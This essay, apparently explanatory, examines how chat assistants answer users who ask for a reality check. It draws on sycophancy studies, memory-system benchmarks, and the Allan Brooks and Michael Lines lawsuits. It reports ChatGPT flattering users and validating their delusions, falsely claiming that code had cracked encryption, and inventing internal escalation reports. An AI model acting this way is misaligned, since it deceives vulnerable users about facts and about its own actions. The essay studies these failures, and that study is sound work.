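# How AI assistants should answer when a user asks for a reality check

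## What is a user asking for when they ask for a reality check?

In a reality-check request, a user explicitly asks an AI assistant to judge whether the user's belief, plan, conduct or state of mind is sound. People make these requests to chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, often late in a conversation that began as something else. In one invented example, a woman has spent an hour complaining to an assistant about a friend, Maya, who keeps cancelling on her. The assistant has sympathised throughout, and at one point called Maya's behaviour a pattern of disrespect. The woman has decided to drop Maya from a group holiday and has half written the message. Then she types, "Be honest, am I being unreasonable?" The assistant replies that she isn't, and that she has been more patient than most people would be.

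That reply may well be right, but she can't tell, because the assistant based it on the same hour of text she was trying to step back from.

A request for a reality check can be about the user's conduct, and the usual question is then "was I wrong?". Researchers can find many such questions on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) turned ten of the forum's posts into dilemmas that any student might have, each ending in some version of "Was I wrong?". To answer, an assistant needs to know what each person did and what people ordinarily owe each other, but it normally hears only one side.

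Other requests concern a belief or a plan ("is this crazy?"). Here the assistant can often check facts that don't depend on how the user tells the story, such as whether a formula works or whether someone's savings would last a year without a salary. Questions about the user's own state of mind ("am I delusional?") are harder, because the assistant has only what the user types, and the user's reliability is in doubt. Sometimes the user asks about the conversation itself ("are you just telling me what I want to hear?"), and the assistant has to assess its own earlier replies in the transcript.

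Real requests mix these. Someone who asks "am I crazy to think I've discovered something?" is asking about both a belief and a state of mind. An assistant can answer only the easier question by saying "You're not crazy," which may be true even if the discovery is worthless.

Users do three other things that resemble asking for a reality check. One is pushing back on an answer, for example by asking "are you sure?". Jain and colleagues describe a common test in which the tester asks a question, challenges the reply, and sees whether the model changes it. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call it stance instability when the model gives way without new evidence. A user who pushes back is questioning the assistant's answer, while one who asks for a reality check is asking whether their own view is right. The difference matters for testing, because a model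 that never changes its answer under "are you sure?" would pass a pushback test but could still fail the woman in the example by continuing to agree with her, as it has for the past hour.

A request for feedback on a piece of work is also close to a request for a reality check, but the user and the assistant can both inspect the work, which they can't do with Maya. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that ignores the traditional syllable count. OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the syllable count, which anyone can check.

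A user may also be venting. Someone who writes that they feel lonely tonight has not asked for a verdict (the part of an answer that tells the user whether they are right, wrong, reasonable or mistaken), and the Model Spec's example reply to that message offers company and asks what would help. But people also vent by asking questions. "Am I being unreasonable?" can be a request for comfort or for a verdict, and the words alone don't show which. In this woman's case, "Be honest" and a half-written message both suggest that she wants the verdict.

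### What the assistant answers from

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, every message so far from both sides, and any stored memory. The model has no separate assessment of Maya from before the complaining started. Its own phrase about a pattern of disrespect is in the context with everything the user typed, and affects the next reply in the same way.

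Contexts can be very long. Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, and the average student built up about 34,000 tokens over 90 queries. They note that some models accept more than a million tokens.

Memory features add to this by carrying information from earlier conversations into new ones, usually as a short profile of the user. Companies disclose little about how these features work, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own version, which distilled each student's history into a profile in chunks of 5,000 tokens. If a user's profile already describes a friend called Maya as toxic, a request for a reality check about her in a new chat starts from that conclusion, and the user may not know it.

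None of this is a defect in itself. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) points out that earlier text always influences a language model's later predictions, and that an assistant that forgot what its user had just typed would be useless. The worry is about one kind of influence, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user at the expense of its own judgement.

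Researchers agree more on the word "sycophancy" than on what it means. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured it variously as agreement with false claims, support for the user's side in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question the user's framing of a situation. Li and colleagues try to cover all of these with one definition, which requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering picture of themselves; the reply shifts toward the cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny of premises, calibration or needed correction. By this definition, the assistant is not sycophantic if it tells the woman that being cancelled on hurts. It is also not sycophantic if it moves to her side after she reveals that Maya lied about working late, because that is new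 evidence. It meets the third condition when it calls her patient and ignores the fact that she never told Maya she minded.

An assistant's tone is separate from its verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The assistant can say it understands the appeal and still call the poem flawed, or it can drop its own judgement and say flatly, "I like the poem". The paper calls the first kind of wording receptive, meaning it shows that the speaker has considered the other person's view, whether or not they agree. So when a user asks an assistant to "be honest", a cold tone is not evidence that it reached its verdict independently.

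### Facts and frame

By the time the woman asks her question, the conversation contains both facts about what happened and a frame, the interpretation and attitude that have built up around those facts. The facts should affect the answer, but the frame should not. Here are some lines from her hour of conversation, sorted into facts and frame.

| Earlier line | What it is | Should it move the verdict? |
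|---|---|---|
| User: Maya cancelled three dinners in two months, each time on the day | Fact, as the user reports it | Yes |
| User: Maya apologised each time and blamed her new job | Fact, as the user reports it | Yes |
| User: I've never told her it bothers me | Fact, as the user reports it | Yes |
| User: She only keeps me around for when she's bored | Interpretation | Only as far as the facts support it |
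| User: Anyone with self-respect would have cut her off by now | Interpretation | No |
| Assistant: That's a pattern of disrespect | The assistant's earlier agreement | No |
| Assistant: You've been more than patient | The assistant's earlier agreement | No |

Two of the three facts count against dropping Maya without a word, and both are easy to overlook in an hour of complaint. The assistant's own comments need the most care. They read like a second opinion, but the assistant based them only on the user's account, so treating them as support for that account counts the same evidence twice.

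Facts and interpretations are not always easy to separate. The woman feels hurt, and a decent answer acknowledges that, but her belief that Maya meant to hurt her is an interpretation. Still, she has known Maya for years and the assistant has never met Maya, so her interpretation is some evidence of Maya's motives, though weak.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give the best available support for this framing. They treat sycophancy on factual questions as a fault in the useful process by which a model revises its answers as new information arrives. The model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence behind it deserves. They consider a revision warranted if it has enough support at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true.

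One experiment tested this idea with multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly. It added a claim in favour of a wrong option and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user merely believed it. They also followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party with equally little support, which is hard to justify on the evidence. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer, so a wish to please the reader does not seem to explain much of the effect, at least on exam questions. We can only guess whether the same holds for quarrels between friends.

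Their results also show why ignoring what the user says is a poor remedy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a source described as reliable made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was also reluctant to adopt suggestions that would have corrected a mistake. A model that resists a user's framing can therefore also resist useful facts. If a woman mentions that she never raised the problem with Maya, the assistant should take that into account.

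This is why the useful comparison keeps the facts in place. The clean-context answer is the answer that the same model gives when it receives the relevant facts and the question without the earlier conversation. The frame effect is the difference between the answer given inside the conversation and the clean-context answer. Since a model may answer differently each time, it is natural to write this with probabilities:

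$$\text{frame effect} = P(\text{“reasonable”} \mid \text{facts, frame, question}) - P(\text{“reasonable”} \mid \text{facts, question})$$

Suppose the assistant tells the woman she is being reasonable in 90 runs out of 100 at the end of her hour, and in 60 out of 100 when it gets only the facts and the question. The frame effect is then 30 percentage points. (The numbers are invented. Researchers have measured real differences of this kind.)

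The definition adapts one of Shnaidman's, who had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer to a factual question and then withdraw it. Shnaidman's measure is the probability the model still assigns to that answer, minus the probability it assigns to the same answer with no argument beforehand. The subtraction accounts for the fact that a model finds some wrong answers likely even without the argument. For an exam question, the clean context can be the question alone. For a reality check, someone has to restate the facts without the frame, and people can disagree about which parts are facts and which are frame.

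Measuring a model against itself has a large advantage in disputes about conduct, where no one has a definitive answer. Isley and colleagues showed people cases in which both the top Reddit comment and an AI response had faulted the person asking. Participants still judged that person not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. If a model sides with the user in such a case, it may have deferred to the user or reached a different judgment. We can tell which only by comparing its answer with the one it gives to the same case in another context.

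An answer can have a frame effect of zero and still be bad. Jain and colleagues tested five models on ten dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Even with no earlier conversation, the models failed to suggest any fault on that person's part in 30% to 73% of replies, depending on the model. A clean context also doesn't correct a one-sided story. If the woman never mentions that she cancelled on Maya twice in the spring, the clean-context answer won't take it into account.

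### Whether these requests need separate treatment

One reason to treat reality-check requests as a class is that the user has signalled doubt. The woman is now asking whether she is right, which she hadn't done for most of the hour, and either answer could change what she does in the next five minutes. False reassurance, which tells a user that an unsound belief, plan or act is sound, probably does more damage here than the same flattery would have done earlier, since she will reasonably take it as the result of a check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how assistants can disempower their users, includes criteria for identifying people who acted on a distorted picture of reality or became surer of it. One of its illustrations is a user with delusions of surveillance who thanks the assistant for "confirming I'm not crazy". The criteria don't show how often this happens, but there are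 documented cases, including that of Allan Brooks, whose 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that he had found a new mathematical formula.

The objection is that a request for a reality check calls for nothing special, because every answer should be honest. OpenAI's Model Spec takes roughly this position. It forbids even white lies. For example, if a user who has cheated on his girlfriend wonders whether she will forgive him, the assistant may not say it is sure she will. The Model Spec also requires that the facts in an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases it, and it tells the assistant to be "a firm sounding board" when users want their ideas critiqued. On this view, a special honest mode would imply that ordinary answers are less honest, and it would favour users who know to ask for it.

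The objection seems right about the standard assistants should meet, but it is weaker as a description of what they do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec partly descriptive and partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, looked at conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Reality-check requests are narrower than personal guidance, and sycophancy may be more or less common in them. Still, an average over all conversations would have hidden the relationship figure, which Anthropic then halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with training data on guidance. The improvement also spread to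 other domains, which partly supports the objection, because it suggests that the fault may well be general even if only a particular kind of conversation exposed it.

So independence, more than honesty, sets the request apart. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe wants the assistant to use everything they have mentioned, including their tastes and moods. The woman asking about Maya wants it to use the cancelled dinners but set aside the hour of agreement. An assistant can be entirely sincere, in whatever sense that applies to a model, and still not do that.

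## What have chatbots told people who asked whether they were deluded?

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in 21 days in May 2025. Each time, ChatGPT told him that his discovery was real. We know this case unusually well because Brooks gave journalists his whole conversation history, which contains 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. The New York Times analysed it in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks has also sued OpenAI, and his lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, reproduces some of the replies at length.

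### What Brooks asked

The conversation began on 6 May, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi simply after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. They moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". It soon described his vague idea about numbers that change over time as revolutionary. OpenAI said it had withdrawn an unusually flattering update of ChatGPT in April, so these replies presumably came from the version OpenAI considered more balanced.

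Brooks had not finished high school, and he was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he told ChatGPT to be honest and asked, "Do I sound crazy, or someone who is delusional?" ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". It said he was asking the kinds of questions that "stretch the edges of human understanding" and listed people without degrees who had done great things, including Leonardo da Vinci.

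Within a week the claims had grown. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT ran what it called simulations and reported that his mathematics could break industry-standard encryption, which protects payments and private messages. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 13 May, Brooks wrote, "You sure you're not stuck in some role playing loop here", and asked whether all this existed only "within the matrix of this conversation". He had described the problem almost exactly, but ChatGPT answered, "No, I'm not roleplaying — and you're not hallucinating this."

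On 19 May he wrote, "My brother thinks I'm crazy and that I'm experiencing some sort of mania". He hadn't asked a question, but ChatGPT answered, "You're not manic. You're not delusional." When he asked near the end of the three weeks whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination, ChatGPT told him, "The work is sound."

### How the replies reassured him

ChatGPT gave reasons for saying yes, and some of them were true. But a reason for thinking that someone is sane, or has made a discovery, is evidence only if it would be less likely to hold if they weren't sane or hadn't made one. Here are the main reasons from the replies of 6, 13 and 19 May, judged by that test.

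| Reason ChatGPT gave | Was it true? | Would it also hold if Brooks were mistaken or unwell? |
|---|---|---|
| He kept questioning himself and had asked for expert review | Yes | Yes |
| People without degrees have changed their fields | Yes | Yes, since it isn't about Brooks |
| His code had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys | No | No: a real success would have been strong evidence |
| He wasn't claiming to be a god or a messiah | Yes | Yes, since people can be deluded about mathematics |
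| His brother hadn't seen the work develop | Probably | Yes |

ChatGPT's use of Brooks's self-questioning is the most worrying of these, because it treats a request for a reality check as evidence for a favourable answer. If doubting yourself shows that you are sane, then everyone who asks "am I delusional?" must be told no. This reasoning is partly right, since people with firm delusions often don't doubt them. But Brooks was doubting a particular claim, and ChatGPT used his doubt as a reason to stop doubting it.

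Only the claim about the code could have settled anything, and it was false. According to the Times, ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack the encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. The newspaper showed the work to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who was not persuaded by the formulas or by the programs meant to prove them. Tao said they mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones. Brooks couldn't see this for himself. In its 13 May reply, ChatGPT told him that his code would still work outside the conversation. Running it there is the right sort of test, but ChatGPT stated the result without anyone having done the test.

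ChatGPT also explained away evidence against Brooks's discovery. Brooks used messages drafted by ChatGPT to contact computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, which made their silence count in favor of the discovery, as an excited reply presumably would have.

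ChatGPT's answer about Brooks's brother described the brother's view quite fairly, including most of the reasons to take it seriously, but wrongly gave it no weight. ChatGPT conceded that from the outside the situation "does look wild", mentioning the talk of cracking cryptography, the phrase "Theory of Everything", and the days of work with barely any sleep. It then claimed that these things had misled the brother, who "doesn't know what I know", and told Brooks, "You don't need him to believe you." It also offered to write a simplified version of the story for the brother.

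Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", and cited the long hours without enough food or sleep. She also thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, which Brooks disputes. But the therapist Brooks began seeing in July told the newspaper he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Since two professionals disagreed about this afterwards, ChatGPT had no basis for telling Brooks that he was or wasn't manic, and unlike his brother, it didn't know what he was normally like.

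### The same claims in a new conversation

After ChatGPT insisted that the work was sound, Brooks turned to Google's Gemini, which he used for his job. He described what he and ChatGPT had built and what it could supposedly do. Gemini put the chance that this was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and explained that language models can generate "highly convincing, yet ultimately false, narratives". Stunned, Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

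The Times tested the obvious explanation, that Gemini was the more sensible model. Its reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation, with Brooks's messages and ChatGPT's replies. They used the companies' developer interfaces, which make it possible to reconstruct an earlier conversation. Each excerpt ended with a message from Brooks, and the model wrote the next reply.

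Gemini and Claude answered much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, that he was obsessed with the conversation and that he hadn't eaten that day. Both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

This looks like a large frame effect, since Gemini's answer to Brooks is roughly a clean-context answer and the continuations are answers given inside the conversation. But the comparison is loose. The Times does not say which version of Gemini Brooks used, so the answers may come from different models. Brooks also wrote the summary himself when he already had doubts, and a summary of three weeks' work must have left out many of the supposed facts along with the frame. A proper measurement would keep those facts the same in both contexts.

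The continuation test has limits of its own:

- Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, from a history of more than 5,000 exchanges. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have done worse with more context. It does suggest that a short stretch was enough.
- The article doesn't report how many excerpts the reporters tried, how often they repeated each one, or how they decided that two replies were similar.
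- In the one example it describes, Brooks was expressing certainty. We don't know from this how Claude or Gemini would have continued after "Do I sound crazy?"
- Both models date from 2025 and are several generations old. A company may also give its own app instructions that the developer interface lacks.

Still, it is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Brooks case, and it suggests that his experience was not peculiar to ChatGPT. Anthropic seems to accept this. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour there, told the Times that chatbots in long conversations can find it hard to recognise that the conversation has become absurd. She said the company was working on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern at grandiose thoughts or shifts in mood.

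### What Steven Adler found in the transcript

With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler went through the million words for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He had spent four years at OpenAI, where he was a safety researcher. One of his main findings concerns what happened after the delusion ended.

Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that his language of distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status, and it told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

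ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not trigger a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler knew how these systems worked, but he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

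So Brooks had asked for one more reality check, this time about the assistant's own conduct, and got another false reassurance. By then the premise of the conversations had changed from Brooks being a genius who had found something the world wasn't ready for to his having been deceived by a machine, and ChatGPT's replies had changed to match. On 24 May, it told him that none of it was real, "Not even a little", and that what had happened to him was trauma. This was much closer to the truth, but ChatGPT was also falsely claiming in these conversations to have sent reports to OpenAI, so its confession is poor evidence that it had become a better judge. The Tech Justice Law Project complaint treats the confession as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to Brooks. I don't think it shows that, since ChatGPT wrote it after Brooks had confronted it with what had happened.

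Adler also ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers over the replies. A classifier here is an automatic test that marks whether a message shows some property, such as excessive validation. The complaint reproduces the results for one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT:

| Property | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirms that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
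| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler notes that the rate varied from one conversation to another. Figures for ordinary conversations would also help, because a model that praised every user's recipes would score highly too. And the classifiers detect agreement without checking whether the user is right. They would still have been useful as a warning signal, since almost every message in this conversation triggered at least one of them. Nolan quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI had the signal but had left it "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

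### The lawsuits

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles in 2025. The complaint alleges that they designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic, knew that this would cause depression or psychosis in some users, and sold it without a warning. The Times and Adler both worked from the exported transcript, so there is good independent evidence for the replies quoted above, but it is for a court to decide what OpenAI knew and intended.

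The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Brooks's suit among those California is handling together. In February, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy had granted the request to coordinate 12 cases, recommended San Francisco for them, and put them on hold until they had a trial judge. By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court the number could soon reach 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last years. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

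One of the newer lawsuits concerns a man who told ChatGPT outright that he feared he was deluded. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says that Michael Lines, a Californian in his thirties, was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and told ChatGPT about it that autumn. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and the crew diverted the plane. When he later told ChatGPT about the episode, the complaint says, ChatGPT described it as a kind of supernatural summons.

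On 1 March Lines wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but couldn't really bring himself to believe it. Later in the conversation he said that other people had corroborated the belief, but he was still "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, replied that he was describing "a powerful spiritual awakening", and possibly a divine calling. It said that Moses, John the Baptist and Jesus in Gethsemane had also doubted, and that doubt was "part of the journey". Four weeks later, according to the complaint, Lines survived a suicide attempt.

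Lines wrote that he was worried he was in a delusion. Although this wasn't strictly a question, it surely invited an opinion on whether he was, and the reply gave one.

The reply to Lines closely resembles the replies to Brooks, although Lines believed he was Christ and Brooks believed he had found a formula. Both men were compared to famous figures, and both had their doubt treated as a point in favour of what they doubted. One reason ChatGPT gave Brooks for saying he wasn't deluded was that he wasn't claiming to be a messiah. Lines had claimed to be one two months earlier and was also reassured. The criterion therefore seems to have been a reason that suited Brooks's case rather than a standard the model applied to users in general.

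These are one side's allegations, and the complaint quotes selectively. *Ars Technica's Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus (2026)* also reports that, in the logs, ChatGPT persisted after Lines voiced his worry. Unlike Brooks, Lines has a diagnosis that makes the right answer fairly clear. An assistant that knew about the diagnosis and the flight had good reason to suggest that he speak to his doctor that day.

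### How typical are these cases?

Conversations like these reach newspapers and courts because something went badly wrong. The Times learned of Brooks through a Reddit comment he posted about his experience. Reporters would have had no reason to contact a user who asked ChatGPT the same question, heard that the idea was probably nothing, and dropped it. Early medical work has the same problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues of 17 people with psychosis linked to chatbots, all drawn from news articles published between April and June 2025. Cases like these show that a chatbot can answer a sincere request with false reassurance dozens of times in a row, but not how often that happens.

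Two studies from 2026 have larger samples. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. Jared Moore, the Stanford researcher who led the study, had also read parts of Brooks's transcript for the Times. His team drew up 28 codes for message content and applied them to 391,562 messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

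The logs reveal much more about such conversations than a few quotations in a complaint, and they show that Brooks and Lines aren't alone. But the researchers chose people who had come to harm, so the percentages describe conversations that had already gone wrong. A few very long logs can also make up a large share of the messages.

*Who's in Charge?*, the disempowerment study mentioned earlier, examined about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service, whether or not anything had gone wrong in them. It used automated classifiers so that researchers didn't have to read people's private chats. The classifiers looked for conversations that could leave the user with a distorted picture of reality, among other harms. Roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for such distortion. Milder forms of disempowerment potential were much more common, at around 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.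 Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of the severe cases, Claude emphatically validated stories of persecution and grandiose identities. This resembles what happened to Brooks and Lines with a different company's model.

A rate of one in 1,300 is reassuring for the average user, but it still means a great many conversations because hundreds of millions of people use these products. The study also measured potential for harm, judged from the text, and mostly had no data on what users went on to believe or do.

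The 1-in-1,300 figure is hard to apply to reality-check requests because it covers all conversations, including those about spreadsheets and recipes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 conversation in 500 contains such a request and that half of the severe cases occur in those conversations. Then 1.3 million conversations would include 2,600 with a request, and 500 of those, or about 19%, would be severe. If requests were ten times as common, the rate would be about 2%. The actual rate for people who ask something like "be honest, am I delusional?" could be inside or outside that range.

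## Does the earlier conversation change the answer?

When Allan Brooks took his discovery to Gemini, he changed two things at once. He left the conversation with ChatGPT behind, and he wrote a new account of the facts. In controlled experiments, researchers change only the conversation. They ask the same model the same question with and without earlier text in its context, and compare the answers. Earlier text often makes a model more likely to side with the user, but the size of the shift varies greatly between models and is close to zero in some.

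### Personal dilemmas after two weeks of chat

Jain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a reality-check request. They used ten dilemmas that end in questions like "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The context came from 38 students who had used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, for anything they would normally ask an assistant, including help with statistics coursework, recipes and stress. The researchers then posed the dilemmas themselves, placing a student's history before each question as though that student had asked it.

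Five models answered each dilemma under four conditions: with no earlier context, after a student's whole conversation, with a memory profile made from that conversation, and after an unrelated synthetic conversation of the same length. GPT-4o then judged the replies, passing any that even hinted the user had done something wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight.

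| Model | Replies finding no fault, without context | Change after the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

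The paper reports these increases as "+45%" and so on, but they are percentage points, because they are regression coefficients for an outcome that equals 1 when the reply finds no fault and 0 when it finds some. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from finding no fault in 30% of replies to finding none in roughly 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to about 44%. The 75% is approximate because the regression has separate terms for the students' gender and politics, though neither made a significant difference.

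For three of the models, a short profile of the student shifted the verdict much more than the full conversation it came from, so the amount of text can't be the main explanation. The profile also came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents, but their design can't separate the two. A commercial product would probably include both as well, so its users would get the combined effect.

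Replies that found no fault also became more common after synthetic conversations, even though these contained nothing about the student or the dilemma. The researchers made them by joining short exchanges from UltraChat, a collection generated by ChatGPT about facts and writing tasks, to match the length of each student's history. The increase was 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is about as much as the student's real conversation added.

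Nobody has established why. One plausible reason is that models pick up patterns from their context, and a long conversation in which the assistant does what the user asks is a pattern of compliance. Another is that long contexts make some models worse at judging. Llama 4 Scout is the best candidate for this, since it produced gibberish after 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the students' own. The researchers excluded those cases, but the remaining replies may have been worse in ways that were harder to see. A reply that no longer addresses the dilemma is unlikely to point out the user's mistake, so it would count as sycophantic even if it contained no flattery.

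Jain and colleagues also tested whether models explain political topics from the user's point of view. The students rated how closely explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own politics. Having a conversation in the context made no significant difference by itself, but explanations moved toward a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately. With the dilemmas, how well a model understood the student's personality had no significant effect. The political result may still matter for reality checks, because a user who has complained for an hour has already told the model their view.

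These students' histories, though, contained no facts about the dilemmas and no interpretation of them, so the measured shift comes only from having a history with the user, or from having any history at all. An hour-long conversation in which the assistant has already called Maya disrespectful also includes an interpretation of the quarrel, and this experiment did not test the effect of that.

### What stored memory does to an answer

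In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built conversations that relate to the question asked afterward. Their benchmark, MIST, starts from 598 existing test questions, 398 about science and medicine and 200 about moral dilemmas with an accepted answer. For each science or medical question, a model writes a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong option, and for each moral question, a principle that would make the immoral act seem acceptable. Two models then play an assistant and a user who holds this view, with up to four turns each.

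Afterwards the tested model gets the original question. In one condition the whole conversation precedes it. In the others, one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS or Zep, has processed the conversation, and the model sees only the notes that the system kept. Bensal and colleagues count how often a model that had answered correctly without any context now chooses the wrong option the user favoured. These are the rates for the moral questions:

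| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

On science and medicine the differences were much smaller. Rates ran from 4.9% to 9.1% with the whole conversation and from 6.4% to 17.9% with memory, and MiniMax did no worse with MemOS than with the conversation itself. Some of this is inconsistency. When GPT-5.2 answered the science questions again with no context, it switched to the favoured wrong option 4.8% of the time, against 4.5% after the conversation. A short conversation with a mistaken user therefore had no visible effect on GPT-5.2's answers to science questions. It had a modest effect on moral questions, where the rate rose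 from 1.0% to 5.7% in the same set of runs.

Notes can do more harm than the conversation they summarise because they can keep a user's claim and leave out its context. In the paper's example, a user says that 115 degrees is a realistic normal limit for bending a knee, and the assistant agrees that this seems sensible. The memory system stores a note that the user thinks 115 degrees is the maximum, and the model later picks 115 instead of the right answer, 135. Mem0 and MemOS draw their notes mainly from what the user said, so they tend to keep the user's claim but omit any objection from the assistant. A profile could similarly record Maya as a toxic friend and leave out that the user never told her she minded.

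In a further test that supports this account, Bensal and colleagues kept the prompt that introduces memories but replaced the notes with the original conversation. The rate on moral questions fell from 31.2% to 21.4%, so the content of the notes matters. But the rate fell again, to 12.6%, when they gave the model the same conversation with a minimal prompt. Merely presenting text as memory seems to give it extra authority, which fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion about the instruction to personalise.

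MIST also gives the best evidence here on how the assistant's earlier agreement affects its later answers. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-5.2 gave in on 15.5% of the moral questions if the earlier assistant had supported the user's view and on 5.3% if it had been critical, although the user's claims were equally wrong in both cases. With Mem0, the assistant's attitude made almost no difference (43.7% and 42.1%), as expected of a system that mostly discards what the assistant said.

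The memory figures probably overstate the effect a typical user would see. In the test, memory held only the user's mistaken view, while a real profile would also hold many unrelated notes, such as the user's job and dietary preferences. The tested systems also aren't the ones used in ChatGPT or Claude. A model may also treat a note about a user's moral principle as a request to answer by that principle, which is a different error from being persuaded. The comparison with plain chat history is more reliable because both conditions start from the same conversation.

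### The same falsehood fifty times

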